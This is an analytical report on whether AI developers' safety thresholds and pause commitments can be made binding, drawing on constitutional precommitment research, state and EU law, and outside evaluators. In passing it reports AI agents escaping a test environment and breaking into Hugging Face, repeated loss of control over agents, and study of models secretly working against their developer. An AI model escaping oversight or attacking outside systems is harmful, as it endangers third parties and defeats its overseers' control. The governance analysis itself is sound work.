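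The gold standard worked similarly, according to Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland (1995) in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*. Countries promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed rate, but people understood that they might stop during a major war and return to the old rate afterwards. Britain stopped in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed in 1821. Anyone could see whether a country was at war, and a government was unlikely to start a war just to avoid paying out gold.

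A clause in a safety framework needs to be just as specific, stating the condition, the evidence that would establish it, the duties the developer may set aside and for how long, and what the developer must do in the meantime. METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, covered some of this. A developer could go on building stronger models if it believed that other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

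Those admissions were meant to discourage companies from using such a clause, but Karnofsky no longer expects them to work. He thinks that if a company had used one in the political climate of early 2026, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned that they could drop an inconvenient promise without consequences.

A rival's progress is also harder to see than a war. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. A clause that depends on those facts leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it. The developer can also help bring about the condition that releases it. If Larkfield and its rival may each go ahead once the other seems about to, a rumour could release both from their commitments.

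So it matters a great deal who decides whether the condition is met. Frederick Schauer observes in *The Annoying Constitution* that constitutional limits often invalidate laws that are good policy and morally sound. This affects who should apply the limits, because officials with a good idea will be reluctant to rule that the constitution forbids it. Even if Larkfield's directors are honest and right about the model, they could still be the wrong people to rule on their own exception.

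The earlier figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a better judge would help. Suppose an outside panel decides whether Larkfield may set the pause aside. It refuses 20 percent of the time when it should agree, and agrees 10 percent of the time when it should refuse. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 2, and it is also 2 at p = 0.7. The better of the two simple rules gives an expected loss of 3 in each case. A panel that knew too little to do better than the directors would not bring this reduction.

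### Promises that depend on rivals

If the main objection to a pause is that rivals will not join it, a developer can promise to stop if they do too. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) uses a model to show when such a promise could help. In the model, developers race for a prize, and each can work carefully or cut corners. Cutting corners is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

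Suppose the prize is worth 80. A developer that cuts corners works 1.5 times as fast, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much to it, but has a 50 percent chance of disaster. In the simplest version of the race, where the prize outweighs everything else, Larkfield's expected winnings are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield is careful | 40 | 0 |
| Larkfield cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

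Whatever the rival does, Larkfield gains more by cutting corners, and the rival is in the same position. Both end up with 30 when they could have had 40. Han and his co-authors find that this trap exists only when the risk of disaster is within a certain range. At this speed, if the risk is below a third, two developers that cut corners do better than two careful ones. If it is above about 78 percent, caution spreads without any agreement, because developers copy whoever is doing well and the reckless ones usually fail. The model includes only the developers' own gains, so it understates the case for caution when a disaster would also harm the public.

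A conditional promise removes the fear of being the only careful developer, but not the temptation to cheat. If the rival keeps its word, Larkfield can still win 60 by breaking its own. A later paper by Han and his colleagues, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), models developers that choose whether to sign a safety agreement and are penalised if they sign and then break it. This produced good outcomes across the short races they studied. With the payoffs in the table, any penalty above 20 would remove the temptation to cheat. Developers in this model can decline to sign, but those that sign cannot simply revise the agreement. The Seoul commitments left developers free both to decline and to revise.

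Karnofsky denies that AI developers are in this kind of trap, because he expects some of them to exploit a rival's pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that separates these cases. A promise conditional on the rival's restraint can help when both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will not. Such a promise never takes effect when both prefer to race, or when the leader pauses and the laggard races. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, made this complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did so, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

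In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test that July. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

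His plan separates what one company can do alone from what requires others. Anthropic committed itself at once to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company and check its practices. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, would require developers in democratic countries to act together, with help from governments because competition law restricts such agreements. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian states. The evaluators matter to the later steps because a developer that slows down only if others do needs to know whether they have. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

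The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives some idea of how much the condition matters to Amodei. He wants a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. According to Tech Trenches, the wait would be 60 to 90 days if Congress imposed it on every leading developer, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. Amodei presents the shorter wait as an experiment, so competition may not entirely explain the gap. But the gap suggests that a rule covering everyone could require a wait several times longer than a company will accept alone.

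### Who creates political will

Much of this case depends on the claim that governments were not going to act. In February 2026 Karnofsky said that Anthropic had to take the lack of interest in strong regulation as given. Critics reply that a leading developer helps determine how much interest there is. GovAI argues that if only regulation can stop the race, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than it has, though Williams and Freund accept that the politics are difficult.

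One of Karnofsky's own observations supports the critics. He has found that regulators are much more willing to require what developers already do than something nobody does. If so, a developer that gives up its pause commitment makes it harder to get a legal duty to pause enacted. He answers that no leading company was going to pause substantially because of such a policy anyway, and that regulators are better off knowing this. He hopes they will conclude that they cannot leave the matter to companies.

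The following months offer some evidence for each side. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. President Trump dismissed the fears behind the essay, but a White House accord later that month recommended steps similar to the first part of Amodei's plan. Political will was less fixed than it had looked in February. The summer's incidents probably changed it as much as anything a developer wrote, and neither the endorsements nor the accord obliged anyone to slow down.

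Advocacy also invites suspicion when the company behind it stands to gain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, which could not afford to comply. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that the man calling for a slower race was in the lead. A company that had paused at its own expense would be harder to dismiss this way, which is why GovAI thinks a pause could have been a credible signal of danger. Karnofsky, however, expected people to see a pause as a false alarm.

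In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would judge whether that condition was met. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, then he has reasons besides rivals to oppose a pause, and even a promise conditional on every rival pausing would not commit Anthropic to stop.

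## The case that only an outside party can hold the threshold

When Jon Elster first wrote about Ulysses in 1979, he treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but two decades later he had largely given up this idea. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change to a comment by his friend and mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves ..." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that even Ulysses constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

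Seip's remark fits much of ordinary politics. A governing party that expects to lose the next election and entrenches its tax cuts is binding its successors. The remark also fits AI developers fairly well. Their own promises are mostly ones they can revise, while Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to make every leading developer wait much longer between models than the wait his own company is trying out. Competition may explain that gap as well as Seip does. But if Seip was even roughly right, a developer is the wrong party to hold its own threshold.

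In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) quotes Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, and asks why people who govern themselves should obey a text that earlier people made hard to change. He defends constitutional limits by arguing that some rules give people abilities they would otherwise lack. Grammar restricts a speaker, but without it nobody would understand her. Similarly, a rule that fixes when elections take place stops a majority from cancelling the next one, so the people can go on governing themselves. Settling such matters also leaves them time to argue about others.

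A developer could gain something similar from a threshold held by somebody else, because its rivals would have more reason to believe an offer to stop if they stopped too. But Holmes's argument is about people who accept limits on themselves and get self-government in return, whereas a safety threshold mostly protects people outside the company. They need the limit to hold, and it hardly matters to them whether the company chose it. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis from York University in Toronto, argues that a commitment need not be self-imposed to be real, and that critics and defenders of constitutional precommitment both wrongly assume it must be.

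The practical question is then who, other than the developer, can refuse a revision. Suppose Larkfield's board must ask an outsider before it raises its threshold. Let q be the chance that the outsider refuses, c what it costs Larkfield to ask, and G what the release is worth. The board will ask whenever

(1 − q)G > c.

Suppose the board gains 100 from a release (G) and loses 20 by asking the outsider for permission (c), whatever the answer. It will ask unless the probability of refusal (q) is above 0.8. An outsider who refuses half of these requests therefore stops half of the releases, while one who refuses nine in ten stops all of them, because the board no longer finds it worth asking.

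The outsider needs the formal power to refuse and some way to compel a pause, since Larkfield might release the model without asking. It has to know enough to tell a good request from a bad one, and the people it refuses must not be able to remove it.

### Laws that require an explanation

California was the first American state to write safety frameworks into law. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies its heaviest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), such a developer must publish a framework and comply with it, so its own promise becomes a legal duty for as long as the promise stands. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which the statute caps at $1 million per violation. The statute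 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

The same law lets the company change the promise, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days of a "material modification", a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). Larkfield could raise its threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons nearly a month later. The attorney general could not refuse the new threshold, and SB 53 gives him no power to order a pause. In the earlier inequality, the law raises the cost of each breach by up to $1 million but raises the cost of a revision very little.

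The rule against false statements might add a slight further constraint. If Larkfield wrote that new evidence had shown 10 percent to be too cautious, while its directors' emails discussed only the rival's launch, the justification itself could be misleading. A company could avoid that risk by giving competition as its reason, so the law would make the revision more honest but no harder to carry out.

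Developers have also separated the documents they write for the law from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and describes the older Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company's strictest promises appear only in its voluntary policy, it could argue that the duty to comply does not cover them, though the rule against misleading statements might. Zhu adds that Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers cannot check the company's published list of changes against the old texts.

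New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

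New York dropped a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models but kept other duties, including one to explain revisions. A developer that must explain a revision has to worry only about readers who might object, so the duty does little if nobody reads the explanation or if the developer leaves out the important changes. The ban would have applied whatever threshold Larkfield published, so Larkfield could not have avoided it by raising that threshold.

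### The European Commission

European Union law comes closer to such a ban. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, must assess and reduce that risk. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet this duty. Signatories maintain a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with an account of what they changed and why. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, which is a kind of pause commitment. Each developer still defines its own levels of acceptable risk, and the code does not require the AI Office's approval for revisions to them, but the developer cannot revise its duty under the Act.

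Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce that duty. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

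These powers mainly cover the European market. If the Commission ordered Larkfield to withdraw its model, Larkfield could still sell it in America and use it to build the next one. The Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, although signatories to the code are also asked to manage risks during development. This gap matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. The developer can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission does not approve models one by one, so it may learn of a revised threshold only after a release.

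### The attorney general in court

California has laws besides SB 53. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. It alleges, in part, that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

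IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation it can prove, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which OpenAI could easily pay. A court could find many more violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its alleged misconduct, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. Such an order could amount to a pause, and OpenAI's board could not vote to revise it.

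No court has yet ruled on any of this. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major developer had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a trial could be years away, so a suit like this would probably come too late to stop Larkfield's release. Such a suit also depends on information from the defendant. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which received a subpoena in October, and according to the complaint, the true extent of the violations is unknown because the company has not been open about them. The threat of a suit may still deter a developer from a reckless release, especially if a judge grants the order Bonta is asking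 for.

### Trustees and a safety committee

A company can give a decision to people who do not run the business, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot block a change to the scaling policy. If the directors loosened a threshold against the trustees' wishes, the trustees could appoint most of the board, and the new directors could restore the old threshold. By then the model might already be for sale. The Trust's veto over some risk reports might not help either, since the board can remove it by amendment.

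The trustees choose their own successors and own no shares in Anthropic, which gives them some independence. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. By the time of the company's share sale in 2026, a single co-founder who disagreed could stop the Trust from being dissolved. This protects the Trust well when Anthropic's leaders disagree with each other, but less so when they all make the same mistake. If every founder thought the trustees were wrong to want a release paused, the people who wanted the release would also hold most of the power to change or dissolve the Trust.

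OpenAI's equivalent has more power on paper. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed this after OpenAI made them a set of commitments. One was that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the release was within the company's own risk thresholds.

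Under that last condition, OpenAI's managers would gain little by raising a threshold in order to release a model, because the committee could still stop the release. But the committee might not use that power. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders accept or reject an internal advisory group's safety recommendations, while the committee oversees their decisions. A committee that meets occasionally and hears about models mainly from the company's staff may find it hard to overrule the leaders.

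The committee also answers to a board with close ties to the business. When the new structure took effect, every director of the Foundation except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. It also agreed to notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance. The attorneys general can sue the Foundation if it neglects its charitable purpose, which gives these commitments more force than a policy on a website. A year later, California named the Foundation as a defendant in its suit.

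### Evaluators inside the company

The holders described so far share the weakness of knowing much less than the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic has done more to carry this out. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was redacted.

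SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risk, is in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. The terms are much narrower, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* shows with quotes from OpenAI's announcement and its critics. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.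 Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that this arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted, and that it fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz was glad of the work but agreed that it fell short of the promise. He pointed out that none of the four evaluators was assigned to check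 whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments, which is the information anyone holding its threshold would most need.

No evaluator at either company can refuse a revision or stop a release, but evaluators can make it harder for a company to interpret the evidence in its own favor, which raises i in the earlier inequality. For example, METR's November report on automated research came out five days before Anthropic told regulators that it had met that threshold. The report may not have caused the admission, which Anthropic based on its own view of future models, but saying the opposite would have been more embarrassing with the report public.

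The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, was supposed to make outside checks more common. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include no capability threshold or promise to pause, though they include a statement that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

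CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord now has deadlines. After the meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it said. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its four evaluators partly as a way of meeting the accord. According to Mowshowitz, it did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. OpenAI may therefore have had an easier standard to meet under the accord's weaker text.

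As of December 2026, the main candidates compare as follows.

| Outside party | Can it refuse a revision? | Can it compel a pause? | What it knows | Who can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | No | Only by persuading a court | Published documents, incident reports and what a subpoena produces | Voters, judges, or Congress by overriding state law |
| European Commission | No, but the AI Act's duties remain | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Documents and tests it demands | EU courts and legislators |
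| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, though it appoints most directors | Only through those directors or a limited veto | Mostly what Anthropic reports | All seven founders together with most voting shareholders |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No stated veto over the text | It can halt a release | Mostly what OpenAI's staff report | The Foundation's board, with attorneys general watching |
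| METR at Anthropic | No | No | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff know | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | No | No | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | No | Whatever each company agrees to show | The company that hires them |

None of them can veto a change to a developer's threshold. The two that can stop a release directly must rely mostly on information from the company, and METR, which knows the most, can only publish. A developer could combine these strengths by having its embedded evaluators report privately to a committee that can halt a release. It would also need to protect that power from its own board, as the Trust's veto shows.

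### Capture, ignorance and political reversal

An outside holder may come to share the interests of the company it supervises. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, who will want to be chosen again. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but another firm might write its reports with a sale in mind. A developer could reduce the temptation by letting a regulator pick the evaluator and pay it from a fee charged to the whole industry.

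Governments can also depend on money from the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and says the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But the state still sued OpenAI, and its attorney general answers to voters, many of whom do not work for AI companies. In contrast, nearly all the founders and shareholders who could dissolve Anthropic's Trust have money in the company.

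Ignorance is more complicated, because a badly informed holder can do good or harm. In the earlier figures, a mistaken pause does 10 in harm and releasing a dangerous model does 20. Larkfield's directors try to lift every mistaken pause and half of the justified ones. Suppose an outsider with a veto knows nothing and agrees to half of their requests at random.

| Chance that the pause is a mistake | No outsider | Outsider who guesses |
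|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 20 = 5 |

A regulator's random refusals are useful if most pauses are justified, because they stop some bad releases, but they do more harm than good if most pauses are mistaken. People who trust the thresholds should therefore be more willing to accept an ignorant regulator than people who, like Karnofsky, think the early thresholds were badly drawn. An informed regulator would be better for everyone, which is a reason to give regulators the kind of access METR has.

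Political reversal is the hardest objection to answer because it happened so often in 2026. In February the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a privacy group thought the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had postponed the old law, so its main duties never took effect. By comparison, Anthropic's voluntary pause commitment lasted nearly two and a half years.

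Congress could now strengthen or override these state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections earlier that month, and in an exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A federal power to block models may therefore be more likely than it was in February, though President Trump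 could still veto the legislation.

A company can also ask the regulator repeatedly for permission to release a model. Suppose the regulator refuses an unjustified request from Larkfield nine times in ten, each request costs the company 5, and the release stays worth 100. Each request then has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so Larkfield might ask every month. If the regulator's answers are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of eight monthly requests is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. A rule that barred a second request for a year without new evidence would keep the chance at 10 percent.

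Requiring two outsiders to agree would also help. If each independently refused nine times in ten, the chance that both would agree in the same month would be 1 percent, or about 8 percent over eight months of asking. But two outsiders would reject more of the requests they ought to grant, and their decisions might not be independent. An election or a frightening incident could change both their minds at once, and if one was a state regulator, a single act of Congress could remove it.

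## Do rules that are harder to amend last longer?

Requiring an outsider's consent or a larger majority to change a rule ought to make it last longer. Political scientists have tested this on hundreds of national constitutions, with conflicting results. Some of the conflict comes from how they measured the difficulty of amendment. The rest is harder to resolve because the people who write a constitution also choose how hard it will be to change.

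### Counting amendments

The political scientist Donald Lutz (1994) compared the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries. He scored the difficulty of each amendment procedure, mainly by the majorities it required, and found that constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments. Longer constitutions were amended more often because they regulate more details that can go out of date.

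In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) examined 790 past and present constitutions and found that none of their measures of the formal amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on amendment rates. Many of the estimated effects were in the opposite direction from the one expected. They suggested that countries differ in their "amendment culture", the shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, whatever the issue. They measured this culture by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution, which predicted amendment better than the formal rule did. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also note that measures of rigidity often fail to correlate with amendment rates.

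A country's past rate of amendment is a poor measure of its attitudes toward amendment. The rate reflects anything that stayed the same from one constitution to the next, which may include the amendment rule. As *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, the United States scores as a country that rarely amends because it never amended the Articles of Confederation. But any single state could block a change to the Articles, so the score may reflect that strict rule more than Americans' attitudes.

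Still, how long a rule lasts depends on more than the formal procedure for amending it. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2016) gives the example of the United Kingdom, where parliament can change the constitution by ordinary law but politicians usually hold back. It also describes a Greek rule that requires two successive parliaments to approve an amendment, with an election in between so that voters can have their say. In practice, Greeks choose a party for its general programme and hardly think about the amendment, so the election adds delay but little scrutiny. The main obstacle to change is that the parties distrust each other.

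### A better measure of difficulty

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, argued that earlier studies had found so little effect because they measured rigidity badly. Countries tend to protect their constitutions by requiring either large majorities or the consent of several bodies. Among countries where only one body must approve an amendment, 89 percent require at least two-thirds of its votes, compared with 52 percent where three bodies must approve. Counting only majorities, or only bodies, will therefore make some rigid constitutions look flexible.

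His index adds up the share of votes that an amendment needs in each elected body whose approval it requires. Greece needs three-fifths in one parliament and half in the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10. If a legislature has two chambers, the second counts only to the extent that its party make-up differs from the first. Where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parties' shares of the seats in one chamber, and y₁, y₂ and so on their shares in the other, the difference between the chambers is

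d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …].

If two parties split one chamber 50 to 50 and the other 70 to 30, the distance between the chambers is d = √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. Germany's two chambers were about this far apart in 2013, and both must approve an amendment by two-thirds, so Germany scores roughly 2/3 × (1 + 0.28) = 0.85. The average for the 94 democracies in the study was 0.88.

Tsebelis found that countries with more rigid constitutions amended them less often, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in amendment frequency. In a regression with rigidity as the only explanatory variable, a coefficient of 0.335 means that rigidity accounts for 0.335², or about 11 percent, of the variation between countries.

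He also predicted that amendment frequency would vary more among countries with flexible constitutions, and it did. A strict procedure keeps amendments rare, but a country with an easy one may still make few. India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often as Spain, though the two have similar scores on his index. The relationship was clearest for the amendments that country experts rated most important, perhaps because politicians count votes more carefully before attempting a major change.

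Two of his choices limit what this shows about safety frameworks. The index adds only 0.01 for a delay between votes, so it barely tests whether delay works, even though a delay could be enough to hold Larkfield to its pause. He also left out undemocratic countries because their rulers may not respect the constitution. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the procedure, but the result then holds only where people in power already follow the rules.

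Researchers still disagree on which constitutions are rigid. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a later chapter covering 103 democracies, Tsebelis reports that his rigidity index correlates at 0.62 with Lutz's but only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's.

### Whether the rule causes the stability

Even a perfect index of amendment difficulty would not show whether strict amendment procedures cause rules to last longer. Drafters may adopt a strict procedure because they broadly agree with one another, in which case few people would have wanted amendments anyway, or because they expect fierce attempts to undo their work.

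Invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose people in calm countries attempt one amendment every ten years and people in divided countries attempt four. An easy procedure lets every attempt through, while a strict one stops half.

| Who adopts the strict procedure | Amendments per decade under strict procedures | Amendments per decade under easy procedures | What strict procedures seem to do |
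|---|---|---|---|
| Calm countries | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 4 | Prevent seven amendments in eight |
| Divided countries | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 1 | Double the number of amendments |

The true effect is the same in both rows. Strict rules can therefore work even when results point the wrong way, as some of Ginsburg and Melton's do, and a strong negative correlation can overstate how much the rules do. The same applies to developers. Larkfield might be willing to make a threshold unamendable if it expected no model to reach it for ten years.

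### Constitutions that survive by changing

Replacing a whole constitution is the most drastic way around an entrenched rule, but it is common. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that only half of national constitutions last longer than nineteen years, and that those which are easier to amend are generally less likely to be replaced, although extreme flexibility seemed to raise the risk again. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* argues that people will be forced to replace a constitution that is too rigid to adjust to the times. The US Constitution is an exception, since it is rigid but has lasted more than two centuries.

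Tsebelis has doubts about the finding on extreme flexibility. Elkins and his co-authors measured flexibility partly by how often countries actually amended their constitutions, and they included dictatorships, where a constitution may last or fall for reasons unrelated to its text. Among the democracies in Tsebelis's own data, six of the nine constitutions more than a hundred years old were flexible and three were rigid, which fits the idea that flexibility helps. But he had no comparable data on constitutions that countries had abandoned, so he could not estimate a constitution's chances of survival.

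These studies also measure how long a document lasts, and a document can last much longer than the rules in it. Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and Norwegians have amended it hundreds of times. A developer could likewise keep its safety framework for decades while rewriting every threshold. People who want companies to keep testing models and publishing reports have reason to favor flexible frameworks, but a framework's survival does little for people who want a particular threshold to hold.

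### Presidents who want to stay

Presidential term limits are a closer parallel to a pause commitment, because they restrict a powerful person at a time when that person may badly want to escape them. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes them as precommitments by which a country restricts its own ability to keep a popular leader. Term limits also fix in advance when the temptation will arise, so researchers can look at what happened each time a president reached the limit.

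*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) counted 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's last permitted term ran out, and 60 attempts to get round the limit, or about one for every four expiries. The paper's summary says about a third of incumbents tried, which seems to rest on a different count. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of incumbents tried.

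None of the presidents behind the 60 attempts simply ignored the constitution, although this had happened in nine earlier cases between 1870 and 1993. In this report's terms, they chose revision or a convenient interpretation over breach.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
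| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
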